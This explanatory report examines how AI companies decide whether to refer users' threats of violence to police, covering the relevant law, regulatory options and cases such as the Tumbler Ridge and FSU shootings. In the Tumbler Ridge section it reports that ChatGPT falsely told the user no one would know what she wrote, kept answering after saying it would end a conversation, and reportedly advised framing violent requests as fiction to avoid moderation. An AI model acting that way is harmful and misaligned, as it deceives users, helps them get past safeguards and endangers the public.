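# Company rules or government rules: who should decide when AI platforms report threats of violence?

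## Who decides today whether a threat typed to a chatbot reaches the police?

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is the best known, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They use them for homework and office work but also to talk about their lives, and a few write about hurting someone. The companies usually keep these conversations on their servers, where software and staff can read them. A company that finds a threat can report the user to the police without a request from the state, which is called a referral.

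Police who already suspect a crime have long used warrants to obtain records from technology companies. In a referral, the company is the first to suspect something, based on a conversation nobody else has seen, and the police learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them. Its staff make that choice under the company's escalation rules, which cover the whole procedure from the first automated alarm to a referral, including who has the final say.

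### From a typed sentence to a police file

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the disclosure process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. Suppose a man in Ohio has lost his warehouse job and spends several evenings complaining to a chatbot about his former supervisor. On the fourth evening, he writes that he has bought a rifle and asks what time the morning shift usually arrives.

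At this first stage the man decides what to write, and the company has already decided, through training, how the chatbot will respond. The chatbot may refuse to help, or it may end the chat. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is giving ChatGPT the ability to do this automatically when a user fixates on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings. Outsiders see none of this. The man may feel that he is talking to a diary, but *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) points out that the conversation is legally an ordinary record, without the protection that the same words would have in a doctor's consulting room. The later stages all depend on the company being able to read the text. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot look into,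 so it cannot refer those chats to the police.

Next, an automated system flags the conversation as possibly breaking the rules or signaling danger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools the company uses for this. OpenAI adds that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern. The question about the morning shift, for example, means little until one reads it with the part about the rifle. The company chooses which signals count and how sensitive the system is. A lax setting would miss the Ohio man, while a strict one would also flag a novelist drafting the same scene. Outsiders know roughly what kinds of tools exist, but not how many conversations the tools flag or how often the flags are wrong.

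In the third step, human review, company staff read the flagged conversation and decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the content, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", which OpenAI has not published. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six large US companies and found that only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to refer a case. The other five companies' documents do not show whether a person or a program makes that decision.

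### A ban is not a referral

The reviewers of the Ohio man's case can ban him, refer him to the police, do both or do nothing. To ban him, they need only find that he broke the company's terms of use. To refer him, they must conclude that his case reaches the referral threshold, the level and kind of danger at which the company's rules call for a report to the police. OpenAI sets its threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", though it accepts that a user may never state the target, the means or the timing. The threshold does not cover danger to the user alone. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

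Many cases fall between the two tests, where a company judges a user too dangerous to serve but tells no one else. OpenAI says this is normal and that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. The best-known example is the account of the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025. After the attack, it wrote to a Canadian minister that it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

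Companies have a sensible reason to set a higher bar for police referrals than for bans. A ban takes away the man's access to a piece of software, and he can appeal against it, while a referral may bring armed officers to his door. But a ban also does nothing about the rifle, and the company may no longer see what he does next, since he can keep planning on paper or with a rival's chatbot. Sometimes a company has a middle course. Since July 2026, for instance, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. When an adult has named no contact, the company's practical choice is often whether to tell the police or tell nobody.

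Mistakes at this stage are hard for anyone outside the company to correct. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied says it tells users after referring them to the police, so a man whose message staff misread may first learn of the referral from a detective. A mistaken decision not to report is even harder to notice. If the reviewers close the case, the supervisor at the warehouse does not know there was a decision to dispute, and no one is likely to look at the file again unless an attack follows.

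### What the police receive, and what the public can count

If the company does refer the man, investigators, prosecutors and courts decide how to use the conversation, and a report made to prevent harm can become evidence for a prosecution. Referrals do not always go straight to local police. According to a police affidavit described by the technology news site TechSpot, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly written of plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. The FBI alerted the local police, who identified the woman and learned that the user had sent her anonymous messages after the relationship ended. The police could therefore check the referral against the user's conduct outside the chat.

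In September 2026 Florida authorities arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after Anthropic reported messages in which she told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. Cheon and colleagues note, however, that some threat statutes presuppose a threat that another person received or could see, and whether words typed only to a program qualify is a separate legal question. What the company hands over can matter too. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case that reached the country's Ministry of Justice through the FBI. The authorities accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

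Almost nothing was known about how often such referrals happen until October 30, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 between July and September. Rijo lists what the company left out: the countries and agencies that received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, the totals for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations behind the figure. Without these details, nobody can say whether 200 is many or few. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no count of referrals, but it lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. If that pace held into the summer, OpenAI contacted the authorities about possible violence far more often than it received emergency requests from them.

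OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing error rates or referrals by country, and it will decide which findings are worth sharing.

### The law says "may"

Company rules matter this much because the relevant privacy statutes permit a referral but do not require one. The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids communications providers to give the government the contents of customers' messages, with some exceptions. The emergency exception is 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8). Under its current text, as reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, a provider may disclose contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that disclosure cannot wait. The provider may disclose only communications that relate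 to the emergency.

The test is what the provider honestly believes. It doesn't specify how probable the attack must be or require the user to name a victim. In the invented case, a company could rely on the exception with some confidence if it had read about the rifle and the morning shift, but not if it had read only the first three evenings of complaint. One of the act's other exceptions lets a provider give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans conversations for threats would have some trouble calling its finds inadvertent. The emergency wording is older than any of these products, and the same words appear in the text issued by the US government's publishing office, GPO (2010).

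It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. It applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, and Congress did not have anything like ChatGPT in mind. A chatbot user is writing to the company's own program, not to another person. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this makes no difference. She writes that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than twenty years, even though there, too, the user is communicating with a computer. She also notes that a federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that the agent may have copied the language from a template.

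Other lawyers reach the same tentative conclusion. A panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie thought many chatbots "likely" fall under the act, and *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, argues that the act "likely" protects the content of users' chats. As Pfefferkorn acknowledges, the courts have yet to work through the act's definitions.

The doubt about whether the act applies affects how freely a company may report a threat to the police, but the act does not require a report in either case. If it applies, a company that passed on a vague worry would break the law unless an emergency or another exception allowed the disclosure. If it does not apply, the company is still bound by its own promises to users and any other privacy law that covers it.

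Canada's rule for private businesses is in the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000). Section 7(3) lists the cases in which an organization "may disclose" personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Paragraph (e) covers disclosure to someone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens an individual's life, health or security. That is wider than the American exception, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. Unlike the American exception, however, it requires the organization to inform the person in writing, without delay, that it has made the disclosure. Paragraph (d) lets an organization disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law, including one that is about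 to happen. This paragraph doesn't require an emergency or notice to the person.

Van Dort concludes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States. Neither privacy statute settles whether a court could still hold a company liable to the victims for failing to report.

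### Four ways to divide the decision

Referrals in both countries currently operate under self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules. This arrangement gives companies the most discretion, and a transparency duty gives them the next most. Under a transparency duty, the law requires a company to disclose its rules and their results, but not to adopt any particular rule. A company could therefore set its threshold so high that it never referred anyone, as long as it published that fact. OpenAI's promised safety report loosely resembles this arrangement, but it is still self-regulation because the company volunteered it, chooses its contents and can stop publishing it.

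Under supervised self-regulation, companies still write the rules, and a public body approves, audits and enforces them. An auditor could review the Ohio man's file and ask why the reviewers closed it. Mandatory reporting gives government the most control. It legally requires companies to tell an authority about certain dangers or content and penalizes them if they don't. US law already requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. A legislature can combine these arrangements, for example by requiring companies to report explicit plans to kill and leaving less clear cases to rules that a regulator has approved.

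Critics of self-regulation claim that companies should not set the referral threshold alone, because it determines how much risk people like the warehouse supervisor bear, and those people have no say in it and cannot check how staff apply it. Van Dort writes that the lack of clear rules leaves citizens "vulnerable to the whims of providers". The main reply is that a legal duty could be worse. Nobody can list in advance the words that precede an attack, and a company fined for missed reports but not for needless ones has good reason to report too much. More of its referrals would then be about people who would never have carried out an attack, and users who fear a visit from the police may stop confiding in a chatbot when they most need to talk to someone.

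## What happened at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in the Canadian Rockies, and then killed herself. Two of the victims were members of her family, five were students at the local secondary school and one was an education assistant there. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its staff discussed reporting her to the police.

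Some of what is known about those discussions comes from OpenAI and some from journalists. Much of the detail comes from people suing the company, and no court has tested it. The accounts differ on whether the employees who read her conversations wanted to call the police and were overruled, a question that matters a great deal to the argument about self-regulation.

### What OpenAI has admitted

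OpenAI gave its fullest public explanation in a February 26, 2026, letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI wrote that an automated system detected the suspect's account in June 2025 and passed it to human review. The company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to law enforcement because, "based on what we could see at that time", the case did not meet its threshold.

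After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return failed to catch her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The June decision became public on February 20, ten days after the attack, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated calling the police. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered doing so. Canadian ministers met the company's safety team on February 24, and Solomon told reporters the next day that there was "of course a failure", as Taylor reported in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In its letter of February 26, OpenAI conceded that it would refer the same account under its new rules.

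In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account and that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" the community had suffered, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

In the apology and the letter to Solomon, OpenAI admitted that it should have reported the account, or at least that it would now, but not that anyone had broken the rules that applied in June 2025.

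### What journalists have reported

OpenAI's letter to the minister describes a review and its result but gives no hint of disagreement. The Wall Street Journal revealed the disagreement, and other outlets summarized its report. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* says that the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025, and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Israel National News adds that the employees debated whether her posts pointed to a real-world threat, and that some urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI's leaders refused on the grounds that there was no imminent risk of serious harm.

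Fortune summarizes the same report differently, writing that the dozen employees debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert anyone. That would mean the people who had looked at the case made the decision together, whereas the other two summaries describe a decision made by people above them. OpenAI has not publicly said who decided. Its letter to Solomon uses "we" throughout and does not name the person or team that had the final say.

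### What the plaintiffs allege

The victims' families began suing OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They filed seven suits that month and thirty more on September 2, and the Province of British Columbia and the local school board filed another on September 21 (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). By December there were 41 suits (McIntyre, 2026, *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT*).

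The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and that others overruled them. The province says reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but OpenAI's leadership declined. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the education assistant killed at the school, filed an amended complaint on December 8. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), Stacey alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice. Plaintiffs attribute the refusal to the global affairs team, which handles OpenAI's relations with governments. Stacey also alleges that the company's worries about its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies this and says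 that Altman took no part in the decision.

The plaintiffs' account goes well beyond the press reports. They describe a specialist team that had reached a conclusion and a second group, with different responsibilities, that set it aside. That differs from employees disagreeing about an ambiguous case, which is roughly what a review is for.

OpenAI's statement that it found no "credible and imminent planning" appears to contradict them, but both accounts could be literally true. The threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. Investigators might have believed that the user was dangerous and wanted to tell the police, while someone else pointed out that she had given no sign of acting soon. They would then have disagreed about whether the threshold should require imminence, not about what the investigators found.

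The number of lawsuits adds little to the evidence. Sharma found that the province's eight legal claims have the same wording and order as the first eight in the complaint Stacey's family had filed in April. The plaintiffs are evidently coordinating, so an allegation that appears in many complaints may still rest on a single source. Internal OpenAI documents could confirm or refute such an allegation, but the public has not seen them.

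### What the chat logs show

The conversations stayed out of public view for most of 2026. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province. OpenAI also asked the federal court in California to seal the passages that the plaintiffs quoted, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed only narrow redactions. The complete logs remained under seal while the parties negotiated, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read the passages that the plaintiffs selected and compare them with totals that OpenAI calculated from the logs.

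The excerpts start in December 2024, when the user asked ChatGPT for violent stories about fictional characters. McIntyre writes that by May 2025 the user was discussing real places. She raised a hypothetical attack on West Edmonton Mall, a large shopping centre in Alberta, and asked about its security. ChatGPT declined and said it was ending the conversation. She continued, and it produced 67 more replies in the same thread, some about the crowds at the mall and how the police might respond. Days later she described a plan to attack an office complex in Calgary, including the vehicle and the weapon. ChatGPT again declined at first, then continued after more prompting.

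According to *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026), she also told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms, asked whether she should carry out a shooting at the mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. But in another conversation that spring, she wrote, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't." That sentence is much harder to dismiss alongside a named target and access to guns than it would be on its own, where it might seem to be only a disturbing confession.

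ChatGPT also gave her a false impression of who could read her messages. When she asked what would stop her from attacking the mall, it replied, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." She said it couldn't call anyone because it was a bot. It agreed and told her she could tell it anything and no one would know. In fact, OpenAI's software flagged her account within weeks, and employees read her messages.

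OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In its motion to dismiss the suits, the company says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It also says that more than 10,000 messages do not mention Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or any plaintiff.

The totals show that ChatGPT did not simply go along with her, though they are consistent with the excerpts. The thread about the mall contains a refusal, which presumably counts toward the 1,800, but the conversation continued for another 67 replies. OpenAI cites the refusals as proof that its safeguards worked, but each one was also a possible warning, because it marked a prompt that the company's own model would not answer. How strong a warning they were depends on when they occurred and how many concerned real attacks rather than gory or sexual fiction.

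The absence of the school's name shows that OpenAI could not have predicted where she would attack, but it is weaker evidence about whether she was dangerous, since she had discussed other places by name. Stacey's complaint describes a conversation from the day of the attack titled "School Shooting Timing". Even if that is accurate, OpenAI's statement could still be true, because she could have discussed a school shooting without naming the school.

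OpenAI also disputes an allegation that updates to ChatGPT in the fall of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent material. OpenAI says she received a series of cautious replies, complained about the newer versions, and said she would use another company's model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to OpenAI. If she did switch, investigators might learn more about her final months from the other company's records than from OpenAI's.

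The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation systems. Stacey similarly alleges that the chatbot told her to present violent requests as fiction. This matters to the question of referral as well as to the chatbot's conduct, because an automated system has more trouble flagging a threat presented as fiction. Bot Mutiny, citing the technology site TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny what the chatbot did.

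### Where the process may have failed

The public record does not show whether the reviewers in June read the conversations from May. The Journal's report covers scenarios she described over several days in June, while the most specific passages in the unsealed complaint, about the mall and the office complex, date from May. OpenAI's phrase "what we could see at that time" leaves unclear how far back anyone looked.

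If the reviewers saw only the June messages, and these described shootings without a target or a date, they may have applied the threshold correctly. The fault would then lie in the threshold itself. OpenAI later told Solomon that it had since made its criteria more flexible about such details, which suggests that the older criteria relied on them too heavily.

But the account contained more than the June messages. If the reviewers did not read the May messages, their review was too narrow, and a lower threshold might not have helped because they would still have been judging the wrong messages. If they did read them, they had a named target, a claim of access to firearms and a statement that she was going to do it, but no date. A reasonable person could consider that a credible threat and still be unsure whether it was imminent, although many people would expect that person to call the police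 anyway.

The plaintiffs' allegation about the global affairs team concerns a different part of the escalation rules, namely who has the final say. A company can reasonably let one group overrule another, since investigators who spend their days reading threats may come to see danger everywhere, and a second opinion can prevent a false alarm. A manager who overruled them because the evidence seemed too thin made a judgement that might have been mistaken, as the judgements of police officers and psychiatrists sometimes are. But headlines and the company's valuation had no place in the decision, and if a manager overruled the investigators for those reasons, an outside regulator with access to the file would have had good grounds to object. OpenAI denies that this happened, and the evidence now public is not enough to settle the dispute.

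OpenAI's failure to detect the banned user's return is its least disputed failure, and it may have been the most harmful. According to Johnson, she asked ChatGPT about six months before the attack whether people would idolize her as a female shooter. That was in or around August 2025, after the June ban, so she must have been using another account. OpenAI was collecting new evidence about a person it had already judged too dangerous to serve, but it had not connected the two accounts. If it had, reviewers could have read the new messages together with the old ones, and a user who evades a ban to keep discussing shootings looks more determined than one who stops.

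OpenAI may also have missed a chance to review the original case. It told the minister that it had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the work started before the attack. It did not say when the revised criteria took effect, or whether it applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. If the new criteria were in use by the winter, reviewing recent bans could have led to a referral before the attack.

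### Would a report in June 2025 have prevented the attack?

The shooter had "a history of mental health contacts with police", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026), and officers had once removed firearms from the family home. This history is the main reason to doubt that a referral from OpenAI would have changed the outcome. The police had met her in person and, unlike OpenAI, had the power to take away weapons, but she still carried out the attack. They might have filed a report from OpenAI without acting on it.

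The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, because a referral would have put OpenAI's evidence together with the RCMP's. Officers who respond to a call about someone's mental health learn that the person is in distress, but not that she has been asking about security at a shopping mall or says she enjoys thinking about mass violence. OpenAI had that information but presumably didn't know about her contacts with the police or the removal of the guns, while the RCMP had the record of those contacts but not the chats. Each had to judge the danger without part of the evidence.

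The police can check a name against records that the company cannot see, which is an argument for companies to report somewhat earlier than the conversations alone would seem to justify. But the company does not know in advance which users have such a record, so it would have to refer many people who turn out to have none.

A referral in June 2025 could have prevented the attack only if several things had gone right. The report would have had to reach officers who could act on it. The route to them was probably less direct then, since OpenAI promised in February 2026 to set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police. The officers would also have had to take the report seriously, match it with what they already knew, and have legal grounds to act. Canada's Criminal Code, for instance, lets police ask for a warrant to seize weapons when a person's possession of them endangers others.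 Whatever the officers did would have had to remain effective until February.

If each of these four stages had a 70 percent chance of success (an invented figure), a referral would have prevented the attack about one time in four. Saying that OpenAI could have stopped the shooting implies much more certainty than that, but the chance is still large when eight lives depend on it and the immediate downside is a visit from the police. It can therefore be true both that a referral would probably have failed and that OpenAI should have made one.

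The last of the four stages is perhaps the hardest, because the effect of a single intervention would have had to last eight months. The earlier removal of firearms did not keep her from having a gun in February 2026, and a psychiatric assessment in June might have ended with her going home the same week. But after a police visit, her family might have learned what she was writing and locked up any guns in the house, and the school might have known to watch for her. The plaintiffs rely in part on the possibility that other people would have stepped in if they had known.

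The mall and the office complex she named were both in Alberta, so warning them would have protected people there but not at a school in British Columbia. A referral could have protected the school only by drawing attention to her.

If OpenAI had recognized her on the second account in August or the autumn and referred her to the police, the police would have had fresher evidence, and any intervention would have had to work for less time before the attack. Her undetected return may therefore have mattered more than the decision in June, although debate about the case has centred on that decision.

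### What the case can prove about self-regulation

Some of the critics' argument holds even if every allegation in the lawsuits is false. No public body knew of OpenAI's decision or could review it, and the public learned of it from a newspaper after eight people had died. OpenAI has since said it would decide differently today, but nobody outside the company could have corrected the decision earlier.

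The case is much weaker evidence of how often such decisions go wrong. People study this account because of what its owner did later, but an unknown number of the other users OpenAI bans over violence have presumably written similar things and never hurt anyone. If ten accounts looked like hers in June 2025, OpenAI could have reported all ten without much harm to anyone's privacy. If there were ten thousand, the same policy would have sent the police to thousands of people who posed no danger. The decision is also harder to judge fairly now, because anyone reading the excerpts knows about the shooting and the reviewers did not.

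The case also does not show that a legal duty would have led to a referral. OpenAI was already free to call the police and chose not to. Under a statute requiring companies to report imminent and credible threats, the same reviewers would have faced the same question and might have reached the same decision, though the prospect of a penalty could have made them more inclined to report. A law would have been more likely to change the result if it had set a lower threshold for reporting or given the final decision to someone outside the company.

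The right remedy therefore depends on facts that are still in dispute. If the reviewers followed a bad rule, the case supports having someone other than OpenAI write or approve the reporting threshold. If managers overruled sound advice for commercial reasons, it supports independent control over who makes the final decision. If the reviewers never saw the messages from May, better procedures inside the company might have done more than either of those changes. The court is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027, according to EconoTimes. If the judge grants it, documents that could show what happened may never become public.

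## Do other cases show that companies fail to report what they know?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the account and staff read the messages, but nobody told the police. One case cannot establish the pattern of silence that critics see. Testing their claim requires asking four questions about other cases: did the company's systems detect the danger, did a person review it, did the company report it, and could the police have acted on a report?

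The first question matters because a company can fail to report what it knew only if it noticed the dangerous user. A company that never noticed the user has poor detection, which is a different fault.

### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487*. Some of his conversations with ChatGPT became public a year later. WPTV, a Florida television station, reported that in the hours before the shooting he asked ChatGPT about suicide, when the student union was busiest, how the country would likely react to an attack on campus, and how many victims it would take to make the news.

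The victims' lawsuits add much more, though no court has tested their claims. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), by Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the attack, alleges that Ikner spent months telling ChatGPT about his loneliness, depression and being bullied. In the month before the attack, he allegedly discussed the Columbine and Virginia Tech shootings and an earlier shooting at FSU. The complaint also alleges that he uploaded photographs of a handgun and a shotgun, which ChatGPT identified, and that he left the parking garage to begin the attack minutes after his last exchange with the chatbot.

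Mall alleges that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and did not send the conversations for human review. OpenAI's internal records on the account are not public, so she may be inferring this because nobody intervened. Elsewhere the complaint says ChatGPT did not "adequately" detect or report the risk, which could also be true if the software flagged a message and a reviewer dismissed it. Mall quotes OpenAI's description of a small team that reviews users who are planning to harm others, but OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it does not prove that the same procedure existed in April.

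OpenAI says that it identified the account after learning of the shooting and "proactively shared this information with law enforcement" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere. In court, it has argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This could mean that its systems flagged nothing, or that OpenAI thinks what they flagged was too vague to reveal a plan.

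Florida's investigators may be able to find out. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026, and prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to others, along with its policies on reporting "possible past, present, or future crime" (Fortune, 2026). Those documents should show which rules applied, but investigators would also need Ikner's account records to learn whether anyone applied them to him. The civil suits could also reveal those records. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) describes one such suit, which another survivor filed in August.

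Even if OpenAI had caught the most alarming messages, it would have had very little time to act. The questions about the student union and the number of victims came only hours before the attack. In that time, OpenAI would have had to flag the messages, have a person review them and call the police, and the police would have had to respond. The earlier conversations left more time but were easier to interpret as innocent. A student who asks about Columbine may be writing an essay, and a photograph of a gun shows only that someone has access to one. A reviewer who saw the suicidal questions, the photographs and the interest in school shootings together would have had good reason to worry, but the software would have had to group them first.

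The FSU case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI withheld something it knew, and somewhat better evidence that its systems could miss a dangerous user. Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI decides how closely its software monitors users. A legal duty to report known threats would not apply to a company that had noticed nothing, and it might give the company a reason to monitor users less closely.

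### What OpenAI employees said about other users

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms inside the company about failures to alert the police when users described plans for real violence. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, summarized the report. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff at a meeting pushed for more referrals than the 15 to 30 a year that OpenAI typically made, while its legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

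These accounts come closest to what the critics allege, because they describe people inside the company who knew about particular users and wanted the police to know about them. But the summaries don't include how many users went unreported, what those users wrote, or whether any of them later hurt someone. The employees may have been right about the danger or overestimated it. The lawyers also had a point, since privacy law can forbid a company to pass on a vague worry.

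The figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year is the most useful part of the report. OpenAI later disclosed more than 200 referrals for July to September 2026, a pace of at least 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since one comes from a newspaper's sources and the other from the company, but the counting methods would have to differ greatly to explain a gap that large.

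Growth in ChatGPT's use probably explains some of the increase, and better detection may also explain some. Government requests to OpenAI for user data also rose between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but only two- to threefold. Unless dangerous conversations became far more common within months, OpenAI must have changed what it flags, what it refers, or both.

If the main change was to the referral threshold, OpenAI used to know about many users whom it would now report, and it told nobody. The company has conceded that this was true of the Tumbler Ridge account. That would be the best evidence of a pattern, but it would show only that OpenAI changed its mind about whom to report. A company afraid of lawsuits might also start reporting people it had been right to leave alone, and its referral count would rise in the same way.

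### Threats that companies did report

On a Saturday morning in September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night, she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies largely on the arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the statements, which went to a human review team because of their severity. The team reported them to law enforcement, and deputies detained the woman at her home without incident.

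Court records list a felony charge filed on September 30, four days after the first message, under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary". The case shows that a company can detect, review and report a threat quickly enough for the police to act before anyone gets hurt, but not that she would have attacked the sheriff's office. If she was only venting, the referral was a false alarm, even though every step worked as Anthropic intended.

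*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another referral Anthropic had made in August, based on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. On a Friday afternoon, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company banned him and notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended. The man told the Standard he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

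Almost four days is a long time to wait if a man with a rifle intends to carry out his threat. Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to report this threat because its own staff were the targets, so the referral is weak evidence of how the company treats threats to strangers. The sheriff's office case is better evidence.

OpenAI has also made referrals that led to police action, including those about the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son and the Florida user who wrote about harming an ex-girlfriend. The table compares all of these cases on the same questions. "Unknown" means the public record has no answer, and the FSU entries list the plaintiff's allegations separately from the public record.

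| Case | Did the company's systems detect the danger? | Did a person review it? | Did the company report it? | Could the police have acted on a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSU shooting, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Unknown; Mall alleges they did not do so adequately | Unknown; Mall alleges no | Only after the attack | Unknown; the most specific messages came within hours of it |
| Other users described by employees (OpenAI) | Unknown; staff reportedly knew of them | Yes, according to press summaries | No, according to press summaries | Unknown |
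| Threat to Anthropic's chief executive, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, almost four days later | Yes; no arrest by September 4 |
| Threat to a Florida sheriff's office, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; deputies arrested the user |
| Brazilian farmer, 2026 (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, through the FBI | Yes; authorities held him for 54 days |
| Threats against an ex-girlfriend in Florida (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, through the FBI | Yes; police identified the woman |

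Several "unknown" entries concern successful referrals. The public accounts do not establish how OpenAI learned of the Brazilian farmer's messages, including whether software flagged them or who read them before the FBI did. Police files tend to record what a company sent but not how it decided to send it.

### Why the public sees so few of the decisions

The known cases are a poor sample of the decisions companies make, because the outcome of a decision affects whether anyone outside the company hears of it. If a company decides not to report someone who then kills people, police, journalists and lawyers examine the account, but if the person never hurts anyone, the decision stays private.

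Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's reviewers close 5,000 cases in a year without a referral, and three of those users later attack someone. The newspapers cover the three attacks, and nobody hears about the other 4,997 cases. The reviewers were wrong about only 0.06 percent of the cases they closed, but the share of attackers they missed depends on how many they referred. If those three were the only people under review who were going to attack anyone, the reviewers missed all of them. If there were 33 such people and the reviewers referred the other 30, they missed one in eleven.

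The public would see the same three attacks in both situations. It might also misjudge the 30 successful referrals, because someone the police stop in time looks much like someone who would never have done anything. The woman in Florida could be either, and her conviction or acquittal would not show which.

Failures can also go unnoticed because only some cases are examined. OpenAI looked for the FSU suspect's account after a shooting that made national news. If a man tells a chatbot that he will beat his wife and then does it, his conversations may never be examined. Investigators won't always think to ask which chatbot a suspect used. Most decisions not to report remain unknown, and the known failures may be only a small part of the total.

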